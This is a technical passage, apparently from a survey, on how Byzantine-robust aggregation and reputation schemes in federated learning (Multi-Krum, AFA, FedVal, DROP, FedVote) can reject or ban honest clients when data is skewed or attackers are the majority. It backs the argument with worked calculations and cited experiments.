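The server can tell the two cases apart if it has outside information, such as even a few examples that it knows are correct, because a model trained by label-flippers will do badly on those examples. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) proposed using a small trusted dataset in this way when most data points may be false.

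A defence can also rely on an assumption about how attackers behave. The proof covers attackers who can send any updates they like, but updates from one person running thousands of fake clients may resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do. FoolsGold, a defence against such fake clients (Sybils), looks for this similarity, according to Shome and Eiers. This kind of defence fails if attackers avoid the assumed behaviour.

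The remaining option is for the server to keep several models. With five indistinguishable groups, it could keep five, one of which is good. Charikar and colleagues also study this approach, called list-decodable learning. Someone still has to choose a model from the list, but Charikar and colleagues estimate that the number of trusted examples needed to choose grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) likewise notes that a short list makes it possible to use far fewer trusted examples than the problem has dimensions, though the final choice will be inaccurate if all the candidates are.

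## How one round of filtering rejects honest updates

The server has to produce a new model every round, even though no filter can determine with certainty which group of updates is honest. Most filters therefore keep updates that are close to many others and reject the rest. Honest clients with varied data send scattered updates, while attackers can all send the same one. As a result, a filter can reject honest clients when attackers are the majority, and sometimes even when they are not.

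The worked examples below are calculations on simplified updates, not experiments.

### Multi-Krum with an attacker majority

Krum keeps one update per round, which slows training because the server throws away the work of every other client. Multi-Krum keeps several. The server first picks a number $f$, its guess at how many of the $n$ clients are attackers. It then gives each update a score, which is the sum of the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours:

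$$s(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest } n-f-2} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

Finally, it drops the $f$ updates with the highest scores and averages the rest.

Krum sets the number of neighbours using the guess $f$. If $f$ is right, there are $n-f-1$ other honest clients for each honest client, enough to fill its list of neighbours without including any attackers. For each attacker, there are only $f-1$ other attackers. Under Krum's condition that $2f+2<n$, an attacker's list must therefore include at least two honest updates, and its score will be high if its own update is far from them.

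Suppose seven of ten clients are attackers who all send the same update, and the three honest clients send three different ones. The server sets $f = 3$, the highest value the condition allows for ten clients, so each score covers five neighbours. Each attacker's update matches six others, so its five nearest neighbours are at distance zero and its score is 0. An honest client's update matches no other, so its score is above zero. Multi-Krum drops the three clients with the highest scores, which are the honest ones, so the new model depends only on the attackers' update.

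The distance between the honest updates and the attackers' updates makes no difference, because the server looks for seven clients that agree and the attackers provide all seven.

### Multi-Krum with an honest majority

With eleven clients, seven honest and four attackers, the guess $f = 4$ is exactly right, and the condition holds because $2 \times 4 + 2 = 10$ is less than 11. The attackers again send identical updates. Every update has length 1 and is at right angles to every different update, so any two different updates are at squared distance 2. Honest updates would look like this if each client's data affected a different part of the model.

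Each score again covers five neighbours:

- An honest client has five neighbours at squared distance 2, so it scores 10.
- An attacker has three neighbours at distance 0 and two at squared distance 2, so it scores 4.

Multi-Krum drops four of the seven honest clients, however it breaks the tie between them, and keeps all four attackers. The attackers' share rises from 4 in 11 (36%) to 4 in 7 (57%), so they supply most of the updates that the server averages. Plain Krum would do worse, because it would use only one update, and that update would be an attacker's.

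The attackers' updates can differ, as long as they are closer to one another than honest clients' updates are. If every pair is at squared distance $d$, each update scores $3d + 4$, which is below 10 whenever $d$ is below 2.

Krum's guarantee does not cover this example. Blanchard and colleagues' proof assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and vary little compared with the length of the true gradient. For eleven clients and four attackers, their formula requires the typical deviation to be below about a sixteenth of that length. In the example, honest updates deviate from their own average by 2.4 times that average's length. The condition becomes harder to meet as training proceeds, because the gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best parameters. Blanchard and colleagues note that attackers can then exploit the remaining noise.

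The paper's proof also covers a slower version of Multi-Krum that selects one update, removes it from the list and scores the rest again. The paper leaves the version that scores only once as an open question.

### Evidence that this happens

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) observed the same effect in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, which compares Multi-Krum with FoolsGold, their own defence. They report that Multi-Krum removes honest clients when honest updates vary more than the Sybils' updates. In their experiments, ten honest clients each held MNIST images of a single digit, and Sybils trained on images of 1s labelled as 7s. The researchers set $f$ to the true number of Sybils, which they call the best case for Multi-Krum and unrealistic in practice.

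Multi-Krum worked with up to 33% Sybils and failed above that, in a test with at most nine Sybils against ten honest clients. Fung and colleagues describe 33% as the method's theoretical limit, but the condition $2f+2<n$ allows almost half of the clients to be attackers. The equal-distance example, however, would predict trouble above a third. If Multi-Krum drops $f$ honest clients and keeps all $f$ attackers, the attackers' share of the remaining updates is $f/(n-f)$, which exceeds one half once $f$ exceeds $n/3$. The match may be partly coincidence, since real updates are not equally far apart.

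Multi-Krum can also fail on IID data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) divided MNIST at random among ten clients, three of which labelled every image as 0. The final model misclassified 79% of test images with Multi-Krum, compared with 8.5% with plain averaging of all the updates. This is probably because the attackers all learn to predict 0 for every image, so their updates are close together. The result reversed with 30 such attackers among 100 clients, where the error was 4.6% with Multi-Krum and 90% with plain averaging.

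To some extent, filters of this kind are designed to treat unusual honest clients as faults. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, lists "biases in local datasets" alongside software bugs and attackers as failures that training should withstand. That makes sense when a company splits one dataset across its own machines, but in federated learning a biased local dataset may belong to the only hospital that treats a certain disease.

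### Adaptive Federated Averaging and the similarity test

Muñoz-González and colleagues proposed their own filter, Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA), which does not need a guess at the number of attackers. It compares each client with the average of all clients instead of with its neighbours. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. The server averages the clients' models, giving more weight to clients with more data and a better record in earlier rounds.
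2. It computes each client's cosine similarity to that average. This is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. It takes the mean, the median and the standard deviation σ of these similarities.
4. If the mean is below the median, it rejects clients whose similarity is below the median by more than ξσ. Otherwise, it rejects clients whose similarity is above the median by more than ξσ.
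5. It repeats these steps with the remaining clients until it rejects nobody. The multiplier ξ starts at 2 and rises by 0.5 each time, to limit the number of honest clients rejected by mistake.

The test can reject updates that are too similar to the average as well as those that are too different, because a very large malicious update can pull the average towards itself and end up more similar to it than the honest updates are. AFA also blocks clients that fail the test too often.

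Muñoz-González and colleagues state that the test assumes more than half of the clients are good, so the median similarity must belong to a good client. Suppose instead that seven of ten equally weighted clients are attackers who all send the same update, and that the three honest clients all send another update of the same length at right angles to it. For simplicity, the calculation compares updates, whereas AFA compares whole models.

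| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Similarity of each attacker to the average | 0.92 |
| Similarity of each honest client to the average | 0.39 |
| Median similarity | 0.92 |
| Mean similarity | 0.76 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 |
| Cut-off (median minus two standard deviations) | 0.44 |

The three honest clients fall below the cut-off, so the server rejects them. Only the attackers' identical updates remain in the next pass, so the test finds nothing unusual and the server adopts that update.

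### When the similarity test rejects the minority

This result does not depend on the right angle. Suppose that clients form two tight groups, with a share β of attackers above one half, and let $D$ be the gap between the two groups' similarities to the average. The median is the attackers' similarity, because they are the majority. When a share β of values lies at one point and the rest lie $D$ away, the standard deviation is

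$$\sigma = D\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}$$

The test rejects the honest group if the gap exceeds ξ standard deviations, so if $D > \xi D \sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}$. The gap cancels, which leaves

$$\beta(1-\beta) < \frac{1}{\xi^2}$$

At ξ = 2, the right-hand side is 1/4. The product $\beta(1-\beta)$ equals 1/4 when β is one half and is smaller for every other value, so AFA's first pass rejects the smaller group at any unequal split, however similar the two groups are. It therefore makes no difference here whether the server compares updates or whole models.

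The same formula applies when attackers are the minority, and then AFA correctly rejects them. An operator could protect an honest minority by starting with a larger ξ, but this would also protect a minority of attackers. At ξ = 2.5, the test rejects only groups smaller than 20% of clients, so attackers who act together and make up 30% of clients would pass. At ξ = 3, the limit is about 13%.

The calculation divides by the number of clients to get the standard deviation. Software that divides by one less gets a slightly larger value, so with ten clients the test would keep a minority of four but still reject a minority of three. Updates within a real group also vary. Honest clients whose updates happen to point in nearly the attackers' direction can pass, and attackers who send varied updates increase the standard deviation, which makes the test more lenient.

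Muñoz-González and colleagues tested AFA with 30% bad clients and data divided at random. According to the formula, AFA should work under these conditions, and it did. In the ten-client test where Multi-Krum had an error of 79%, AFA's error was 3.0%, close to its 2.8% without an attack. The researchers did not test AFA with an attacker majority.

AFA would correctly filter the eleven-client example that defeats Multi-Krum. The four attackers each have a similarity of 0.83 to the average, above the cut-off of 0.81, so the server rejects them and keeps the seven honest clients, which are at 0.21. The margin is narrow, and the server would accept the attackers if it computed the standard deviation the other way. Sending identical updates helps attackers against Multi-Krum, which favours updates that are close to others, but it can make a minority of attackers easier for AFA to detect.

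### Median rules reject nobody

The median and the trimmed mean, which Yin and colleagues analysed, work on each parameter separately. The trimmed mean may discard a client's value for one parameter and keep its value for another. Neither rule labels a client as suspicious, so neither gives the server a basis for banning clients.

Honest clients can still lose all influence when most clients are attackers who send identical updates. The new model is then the same as if the server had rejected the honest clients. Keeping them matters only in later rounds, because they are still there if the attackers leave or lose their majority.

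Taking the median of each parameter can also discard honest information. In the eleven-client example, suppose that each of the seven honest clients changes a different parameter by 1, and that the four attackers all change an eighth parameter by 1. For every parameter, at least seven of the eleven values are 0, so the median is 0. This blocks the attack, but it also prevents the model from learning anything from the honest clients. With skewed data, a rule that considers one parameter at a time can classify each honest contribution as an outlier.

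An attacker majority does not always control the median. *FedGuard* includes a test with 30 clients, 27 of them attackers using seven different methods, such as flipping labels, reversing the sign of their updates and sending random numbers. On MNIST with IID data, the median still reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 98.6% for plain averaging without an attack. Attackers who push in different directions can partly cancel out, so the median stays near the honest value. But on a harder task, recognising 43 kinds of German traffic sign, its accuracy was 0.4%. The median is therefore most vulnerable to attackers who coordinate, which is easy for one person running many Sybils.

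### Guessing the number of attackers

Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean both need a guess at the number of attackers. Chen and colleagues derived how this guess affects the best possible guarantee and also measured how it affects accuracy. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 16 clients and the trimmed mean, while attackers sent random noise. The guess set how many values the server dropped from each end of the range. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

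| Guess | No attackers, very skewed data | No attackers, nearly uniform data | 4 attackers, very skewed data | 4 attackers, nearly uniform data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

When there were four attackers but the estimate was three, accuracy on very skewed data was close to the 10% that random guessing would give. Chen and colleagues also proved that training can diverge without limit when the estimate is even one attacker too low.

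Overestimating the number of attackers reduces accuracy more when clients' data differ more. With no attack, preparing for seven attackers lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points when clients held nearly uniform data, and by 22 points, a third of the model's accuracy, when the data was very skewed. Operators whose clients differ most therefore have the greatest need for a low estimate, and they will also find it hardest to tell an attacker from an unusual client.

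All of this assumes that fewer than half of the clients are attackers. Otherwise, a more cautious guess can make the result worse. The next table shows what share of the updates Multi-Krum keeps in the two earlier examples come from attackers.

| Guess $f$ | 7 attackers, 3 honest clients | 4 attackers, 7 honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 70% | 36% |
| 1 | 78% | 40% |
| 2 | 88% | 44% |
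| 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | not allowed | 57% |

In both examples, each extra update the server drops is honest, so plain averaging leaves the honest clients with more influence than any filter setting does. But the table only covers attackers who send updates of ordinary size, and plain averaging does not defend against larger updates.

Knowing the true number of attackers does not help an honest minority either. If the server ignored the condition and set $f = 7$ in the ten-client example, each score would cover only one neighbour. The attackers would still score 0, and the honest clients would score higher. Multi-Krum would drop the three honest clients and four of the attackers, then average the updates from the remaining three attackers.

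### The case against removing a fixed number

Valadi and colleagues object to discarding a fixed number of updates, and they illustrate why with an example of four clients and three classes. Two clients have similar data with no examples of one class. A third has examples of that class but a slightly worse model, and the fourth is an attacker. A filter that selects similar updates keeps only those from the first two clients, so the model never learns the missing class.

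Experiments by Valadi and colleagues show how a filter can help attackers. On FEMNIST, with 10% of clients attacking and with limits and noise applied to updates for privacy, Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging. The researchers had set it to drop half of the updates, and the attackers had scaled theirs to avoid looking like outliers. The researchers think Multi-Krum therefore dropped mostly honest clients and raised the attackers' share of the rest. Each round included 30 clients, so if three were attackers and all three passed the filter, the attackers' share would have doubled from 10% to 20%.

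Another filter in the same test, Loss Function-based Rejection (LFR), measures how well each client's model performs on examples held by the server and drops the worst. It removed the harmful updates, but it always dropped 40% of clients. With three attackers among 30 clients, it rejected updates from at least nine of the 27 honest clients every round.

FedVal, their alternative, also uses examples held by the server, but gives each client a weight instead of dropping a set number. The server measures the loss, or error, $L_{k,d}$ of client $d$'s model on examples of class $k$, and compares it with the average client's loss on that class, $\bar L_k$. The client's score is

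$$S_d = \sum_{k} \left[ \max\!\left(1, \Big(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L}\Big)^{s_2}\right) \frac{s_1\,(\bar L_k - L_{k,d})}{\mathrm{MAD}_k} + C s_1 \right]$$

The fraction containing $L_{k,d}$ is positive if the client does better than average on the class. Dividing by $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, a measure of how much losses on that class vary, puts the classes on a common scale. The factor before the fraction gives more weight to classes on which clients' models do badly overall; $\bar L$ is the average loss over all classes. The server ignores clients with negative scores, so the last term gives an average client a positive score. The constants $s_1$ and $C$ are fixed at 3, while the server tries several values of $s_2$ each round and keeps the one that works best on its examples.

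FedVal still converged when 80% of clients were attackers, while Multi-Krum and LFR both failed at 40%. Multi-Krum failed even though it dropped half of the updates, enough to remove every attacker in a typical round if it had picked the right ones. FedVal needed about ten examples per class, and this outside information is why it can succeed where a filter based on similarity cannot. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that colluding attackers could try to manipulate the averages in the score. They expect this to matter little in classification and have not tested other tasks.

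The evidence on fairness is more mixed than their argument suggests. Rejecting updates can exclude people with unusual data, but averaging can also give them too little influence. In one test without attackers, 70% of clients had no examples of two CIFAR-10 classes. Most methods had almost no accuracy on those classes, though FedVal avoided this problem and LFR partly did. FedProx was among the methods that failed, even though it rejects no updates, so filtering was not the only cause. On FEMNIST, where lowercase letters are rare, accuracy on them was 32% with plain averaging and 53% with FedVal. Most of the other robust methods also treated the groups of characters more evenly than plain averaging did.

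### Seven attackers and one honest client

*FedGuard* also reports which clients several rules selected when seven of eight clients were attackers, each using a different method. The clients trained on very skewed MNIST data for ten rounds. One rule was Bulyan, which uses Krum to select updates and then combines values near the median of each parameter. The server knew the number of attackers, so Bulyan kept only one update per round.

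Over the ten rounds, Bulyan selected one attacker nine times and another once, so it rejected the only honest client in every round. The attacker it chose nine times had added a small amount of noise to its model, a method designed to stay within the normal range. Final accuracy was 9.5%, about the same as random guessing. The median, which cannot reject anyone, had the same accuracy.

LFR also kept one update per round. It selected attackers in five of the ten rounds, which implies that it selected the honest client in the other five. Its accuracy was also 9.5%. Selecting the honest client half of the time did not prevent this, because a single harmful update could undo what the model had learned.

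*FedGuard* describes how such mistakes can compound. When a filter accepts a poisoned update, honest clients start the next round from a damaged model. Training on correct data then moves them far from that model, so a distance-based filter becomes more likely to reject their updates again, while attackers who stay close to the damaged model look normal.

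## How reputation scores turn rejections into removal

In a reputation system, an honest client whose updates are repeatedly rejected can permanently lose its influence or be banned. The usual reason for a ban is efficiency, since it spares the server from exchanging models with clients whose updates it would discard. Muñoz-González and colleagues, whose filter AFA includes a ban, estimate that banning would save 28.5% of communication when 30% of clients send random updates.

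### AFA's blocking rule

AFA assumes that each client has a fixed but unknown quality $q$, the probability that its next update passes the similarity test. Training starts with the same belief about every client, a Beta(3, 3) distribution, which is a hump-shaped curve centred on 0.5. Each pass adds one to the first number and each rejection adds one to the second. After $g$ passes and $b$ rejections the belief is Beta(3 + $g$, 3 + $b$), and the server bans the client if

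$$\Pr(q \le 0.5 \mid g, b) > 0.95$$

This probability equals the chance of getting at least $3+g$ heads in $5+g+b$ tosses of a fair coin. For a client that fails every round, it rises as follows:

| Rejections in a row | Probability that quality is at most 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.773 |
| 3 | 0.855 |
| 4 | 0.910 |
| 5 | 0.945 |
| 6 | 0.967 |

The ban therefore comes with the sixth rejection. Muñoz-González and colleagues give the minimum as five rounds, possibly because they number rounds from zero.

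Earlier passes delay a ban. A client with 10 passes is banned after 20 rejections, and one with 50 passes after 69. If attackers only gain a majority late in training, established honest clients will stay for some time, which gives the operator a chance to notice. A stronger prior delays the ban much less. With Beta(10, 10) instead of Beta(3, 3), a client that always fails is banned after nine rounds instead of six.

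Muñoz-González and colleagues measured how quickly AFA blocked bad clients when 30% of clients were bad. In almost every test, AFA took an average of 5.0 rounds to block clients that sent random updates. It took between 5.0 and 13.7 rounds to block label flippers, and it caught all of them except on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, where it caught 90%. On CIFAR-10, it blocked only 20% of the clients with noisy images in one test and 2.7% in another, but those clients did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

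The blocking rule uses only the results of the similarity test. In the earlier example with seven identical attackers and three honest clients, the test rejects the honest clients every round, so the server bans all three in round six. By then each attacker's estimated quality has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, and after 50 rounds it is 0.95. These scores would make the attackers, now the only clients left, look reliable to an operator.

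AFA also uses the estimated quality to weight clients, so honest clients lose influence before they are banned. After five rounds, the server gives each attacker 2.7 times the weight of each honest client. The average moves towards the attackers, and the honest clients' similarity to it falls from 0.39 to 0.16.

### Why a longer record does not help

A reputation score averages one filter's verdicts on a client. Averaging more verdicts reduces mistakes if the mistakes are random and the filter is right more often than wrong. If the filter is usually wrong about a client, a longer record makes the wrong conclusion more certain.

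Sampled cohorts show this most clearly, because either attackers or honest clients can be the majority in a given round. Suppose the server draws 21 clients each round and rejects the smaller group. An honest client is rejected if at least 11 of the other 20 are attackers. The table shows how often the server rejects each type of client when it is drawn.

| Attacker share | Honest client, cohort of 21 | Attacker, cohort of 21 | Honest client, cohort of 101 | Attacker, cohort of 101 |
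|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 25% | 59% | 13% | 82% |
| 50% | 41% | 41% | 46% | 46% |
| 55% | 59% | 25% | 82% | 13% |
| 60% | 76% | 13% | 97% | 2% |

When attackers make up 55% of clients and each cohort has 21, a single round is weak evidence of which side is larger. After 10 rounds, an honest client has about a 61% chance of having more rejections than passes. That chance rises to about 96% after 100 rounds and is practically 100% after 1,000. A small attacker majority therefore decides the long-run outcome, even though honest clients pass many individual rounds.

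Syros and colleagues designed DROP's reputation score for cohorts in which attackers are the majority by chance. The server sorts each round's updates into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. Clients in that cluster gain penalty points, and clients in the larger cluster lose some, down to a minimum of zero. The server excludes clients with any penalty points from the average and can ban those whose score passes a limit. Syros and colleagues state that the score identifies honest clients correctly as long as attackers make up less than 50% of the whole federation.

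A simple version of this score shows how much depends on attackers being a minority. Suppose each penalty or reward is one point, a client is banned at five points, and cohorts have 21 clients. With 45% attackers, an attacker lasts about 17 rounds on average before being banned, and an honest client lasts about 730. With 55% attackers, these numbers swap, and honest clients last only about 17 rounds.

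Syros and colleagues tested DROP with attacker shares of 20% and 40%. They also tested DROPlet, a lighter version that uses only the clusters and the penalty score. With 40% attackers, DROPlet kept the backdoor's success rate below 1% on two datasets, but the rate was 99.7% on the third, CINIC-10, where full DROP kept it to 2.4%. Full DROP also retrains the model with the help of a small set of clean examples, so its success does not show that the penalty score is enough.

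*Federated Learning via Plurality Vote* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2021) presents FedVote, a scheme whose dependence on a majority is especially clear. Each client sends every parameter as either +1 or −1, and the server takes a vote on each one. A client's credibility is the share of its parameters that matched the result of the vote, averaged over rounds with recent rounds counting more. The server uses credibility to weight clients in the model it sends out. Yue and colleagues assume that at least 50% of clients behave normally, and they treat the result of the vote as correct.

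They also prove why voting works under that assumption. If clients make independent errors and the average error probability $s$ is below one half, the vote of $M$ clients gets a parameter wrong with probability at most

$$\big[2s\,e^{1-2s}\big]^{M/2}$$

For $s = 0.3$ this limit is 18% with 31 clients and 0.4% with 101. Because the votes have only two options, the same formula applies in reverse. If $s = 0.7$, these percentages are the upper limits on the probability that the vote gets a parameter *right*.

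Yue and colleagues tested FedVote with 15 attackers and 16 honest clients, a split closer to even than in most studies. Accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 fell by less than 7% under each of the three attacks they tried. But if one of the honest clients had been an attacker instead, attackers would have been the majority. In a simplified case where honest clients agree on every parameter and attackers always send the opposite, the smaller group's credibility halves each round with the paper's settings, even if that group is the honest clients. After five rounds, it is 3% of its starting value.

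### How each removal makes the next more likely

Bans change the attacker share β, which has stayed fixed so far. With 55 attackers and 45 honest clients, banning one honest client raises β from 55% to 55.6%. Attackers then win slightly more rounds, so the server rejects and bans honest clients more often, which raises β again.

The next table shows this process for cohorts of 21, assuming that a client's chance of removal in each period is one fifth of its chance of rejection.

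| Period | Attacker share, starting at 45% | Attacker share, starting at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 43% | 57% |
| 2 | 41% | 59% |
| 3 | 38% | 62% |
| 4 | 34% | 66% |

When attackers make up less than half of the clients, the feedback helps the operator, because each banned attacker makes the next one easier to identify. If attackers are the majority, the server keeps removing clients until only attackers remain. In the second column, the server has removed 45% of the honest clients after four periods, but only 13% of the attackers.

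A removal rule's collapse point is the attacker share above which it removes honest clients instead of attackers. If a rule only compares group sizes, its collapse point is one half, because swapping the sizes of the two groups swaps which one it removes. A more cautious rule can have a higher collapse point. AFA with ξ = 2.5 rejects only groups smaller than 20%, so it keeps honest clients until attackers exceed 80%, but it also keeps attackers who make up between 20% and 80%. More generally, if a rule treats the two groups symmetrically and removes attackers when their share is below $x$, it removes honest clients when the attacker share is above $1-x$.

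Some systems build this feedback in deliberately. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) proposes a filter called R2-NNM for projects that anyone can join. The filter replaces each update with an average of its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to those from clients with a good reputation, and then applies Multi-Krum. Clients that pass gain reputation, so they have more influence on the next round's averages. Bouchiha and Blanc intend this loop to stop attackers from slowly gaining trust. If attackers are the majority, the same loop would increase their influence.

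A server can also reduce a client's weight instead of banning it. *FLARE* (2025) multiplies each update by the client's reputation, and argues that this preserves more variety among clients than including or excluding them outright. No client is permanently removed, so honest clients could recover if the attackers left. Until then, their influence can be very small. If seven attackers each have a reputation of 0.9 and three honest clients each have 0.1, the honest clients supply 4.5% of the average instead of 30%.

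### How an honest majority can collapse

Honest clients can lose their majority even if they start with one. Let $h$ and $a$ be the numbers of honest clients and attackers, and suppose that a fraction $u$ of the honest clients and a fraction $v$ of the attackers leave each round. After $t$ rounds the ratio of attackers to honest clients is

$$\frac{a_t}{h_t} = \frac{a_0}{h_0}\left(\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right)^t$$

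The ratio grows whenever $u > v$, so the attacker share rises if honest clients leave at a faster rate than attackers. Attackers catch up after

$$t = \frac{\ln(h_0/a_0)}{\ln\big((1-v)/(1-u)\big)}$$

rounds. With 55 honest clients leaving at 5% a round and 45 attackers leaving at 2%, this gives 6.5, so attackers are the majority by round 7. At that point about 38 honest clients and 39 attackers remain. The filter then favours the attackers, and the honest clients leave faster still.

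The rates in this example are assumptions, but $u$ could exceed $v$ because honest clients with unusual data can look more suspicious than attackers who design their updates to look normal. Honest clients may also leave voluntarily, for example because they earn nothing for rejected work, while fake clients stay as long as the attacker wants.

In a test on German traffic signs by Bouchiha and Blanc, a filter called AutoDFL rejected honest clients 31% of the time and attackers 18% of the time, although only 6 of the 20 clients were attackers. AutoDFL ranks updates by how much they improve accuracy on validation data, so it tends to miss backdoors, which hardly change accuracy. If each client's chance of removal per round were a tenth of its rejection rate, attackers would become the majority in round 67.

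The size of the penalty relative to the reward also matters. If DROP's penalty for a suspicious update were twice its reward for a normal one, honest clients would drift towards a ban once the server flagged them in more than a third of rounds. With cohorts of 21 clients, this would happen at an attacker share of about 48%.

Some systems penalise every client in a bad round, which makes honest clients harder to distinguish from attackers. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), every client starts with a reputation of 1. If the model's error rises too much after a round, the server lowers the reputation of everyone who took part. After a good round, it raises their reputations slightly. The paper acknowledges that honest clients lose reputation when they share a round with an attacker, but describes the loss as momentary.

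How long an honest client's score stays low depends on how often it shares a round with an attacker. Suppose one attacker is enough to spoil a round. In a cohort of ten, an honest client then shares a round with at least one attacker 61% of the time if β, the share of clients that are attackers, is 10%, and 96% of the time if β is 30%. Attackers spoil every round they join, so at 30% honest clients and attackers have almost the same record, and the score stops being useful well before attackers are a majority.

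### Measured honest exclusion

Studies of reputation systems usually report how many attackers the systems catch, but only a few also count the honest clients removed. *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) reports both. Its system estimates each client's reliability over many rounds and removes clients that fall below a threshold. The dishonest clients tested misreport their computing resources or add more noise to their updates than the rules allow, so they are not necessarily trying to poison the model.

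With 100 clients, 10 of them dishonest, the system removed every dishonest client and no honest ones when the data were IID. With non-IID data it made mistakes. The largest numbers came from ADULT, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year:

| Reliability threshold | Honest clients removed (of 90) | Dishonest clients remaining (of 10) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
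| 0.10 | 0 | 1.4 | 56.3% |
| 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 49.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.1 | 0 | 46.9% |
| 0.25 | 7.6 | 0 | 63.1% |
| 0.30 | 10.0 | 0 | 58.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.20 removed the last few dishonest clients, but more than tripled the number of honest clients removed. At 0.30 the system removed as many honest clients as dishonest ones. Honest clients were still the majority, since every dishonest client was gone. The effect of losing honest clients on accuracy is unclear, because accuracy rose and fell regardless of how many were removed.

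Madabushi and colleagues also varied the share of dishonest clients on FMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Their method removed no honest clients at any share, and with non-IID data at most 2.6 dishonest clients remained on average. The highest share tested must be 30%, although the paper gives it as 0.50. The row labeled 0.50 shows only five removals among 100 clients and no dishonest clients remaining, so its true share must be 5%.

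Part of MURIM's reliability check compares clients with one another by measuring how far each client's contribution lies outside the middle half of all contributions. If clients form two tight groups, this test can flag a group only when it contains less than a quarter of the clients, so it would start to flag honest clients when attackers exceeded three quarters. The check on computing resources compares each client's speed with that client's own report, so a majority of attackers would not reverse it.

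Bouchiha and Blanc measured how often seven filters rejected honest clients and simulated the reputation scores that would result. The table shows results for six of the filters on non-IID CIFAR-10 under the A3FL backdoor attack, with 6 attackers among 20 clients. It leaves out the seventh, NNM, a version of R2-NNM without reputation, because the two had almost the same results.

| Filter | Attackers rejected | Honest clients rejected | Honest clients' final score | Attackers' final score |
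|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 98% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| R2-NNM | 98% | 24% | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| FLAME (keeps the largest cluster) | 99% | 40% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| SSMTD (drops updates below the median score) | 99% | 46% | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| AutoDFL (ranks by accuracy) | 53% | 28% | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| DeepSight (combines several clusterings) | 0% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Reputation scores closely followed the filters' errors. SSMTD rejected honest clients almost half the time, so their scores were low. DeepSight never flagged anyone, so the attackers ended with good reputations. Bouchiha and Blanc regard this as a strength because the score accurately reflects the filter, but it also means that the score cannot correct the filter.

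Many of these rejections happen because the filter keeps a fixed number of updates. Multi-Krum kept 13 of 20 in the main tests, so it had to reject at least one of the 14 honest clients each round, or 7%, even if it caught all six attackers. Before the attackers became active, it had to reject 7 of 20 well-behaved clients, or 35%. In 100-round tests on clothing images, Multi-Krum rejected 7% of well-behaved clients when the attack started in round 0, 18% when it started in round 30 and 26% when it started in round 60. The fixed quota alone would produce these three rates if inactive attackers count as well-behaved clients. Bouchiha and Blanc suggest a different explanation, that attackers who start later have had more time to blend in.

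The harm from these rejections depends on which clients receive them. The simulated scores assume that a filter rejects every honest client with the same probability, independently each round. On that assumption, AFA's blocking rule would ban fewer than 0.1% of honest clients at a rejection rate of 26%. At 47%, close to SSMTD's rate, it would ban about 6% of them within 21 rounds.

Real rejections are unlikely to be so evenly spread, because a client with unusual data has unusual data every round. If a filter rejected the same quarter of honest clients every round, the average rejection rate would still be 25%, but AFA's rule would ban that quarter in round six. Some honest clients could therefore be at risk of removal under Multi-Krum, even though the average score for honest clients is 0.80.

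None of these experiments had a majority of attackers. AFA's, MURIM's, and Bouchiha and Blanc's tests stop at 30% attackers, and FedVote's test reaches 48%, with 15 attackers among 31 clients. The claim that reputation systems expel honest clients above the collapse point therefore rests on the arithmetic of their rules and on measured failures of the filters they use. In *FedGuard*'s test, for example, Bulyan rejected the only honest client in all ten rounds.

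### Sybils and symmetric reputation

A similar problem arises in peer-to-peer networks, where participants rate one another and a formula turns the ratings into reputations. A formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the participants are. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) showed that a symmetric formula cannot resist Sybils unless it gives everyone the same reputation.

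An attacker can copy the entire network by creating a fake twin for every participant and having the twins rate one another exactly as the originals do. A symmetric formula must give each twin the same reputation as its original, so the attacker controls an identity with the highest reputation in the network.

Cheng and Friedman also found that some asymmetric formulas resist Sybils. An asymmetric formula can, for example, measure reputation from one participant's viewpoint. Fake identities that praise one another then gain little unless that participant, or someone it trusts, has a good opinion of at least one of them. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* builds on Cheng and Friedman's result to propose stronger requirements.

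The reputation scores in AFA, DROP and FedVote are symmetric in this sense, since every client starts with the same score and the server applies the same formula to all. The results for peer-to-peer networks do not transfer directly, because federated clients send updates instead of rating one another. But an attacker can still create a fake group that mirrors the honest one, and the server has no trusted reference for telling the two apart.

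Sybils also weaken bans. If a banned attacker can enrol again under a new name, the number of attackers never falls, and $v$ in the earlier formula is effectively zero. Any steady loss of honest clients then leads to collapse. With 55 honest clients and 45 attackers, losing 1% of the remaining honest clients each round would make the two groups equal in size by round 20. With 90 honest clients and 10 attackers, this would take 219 rounds.

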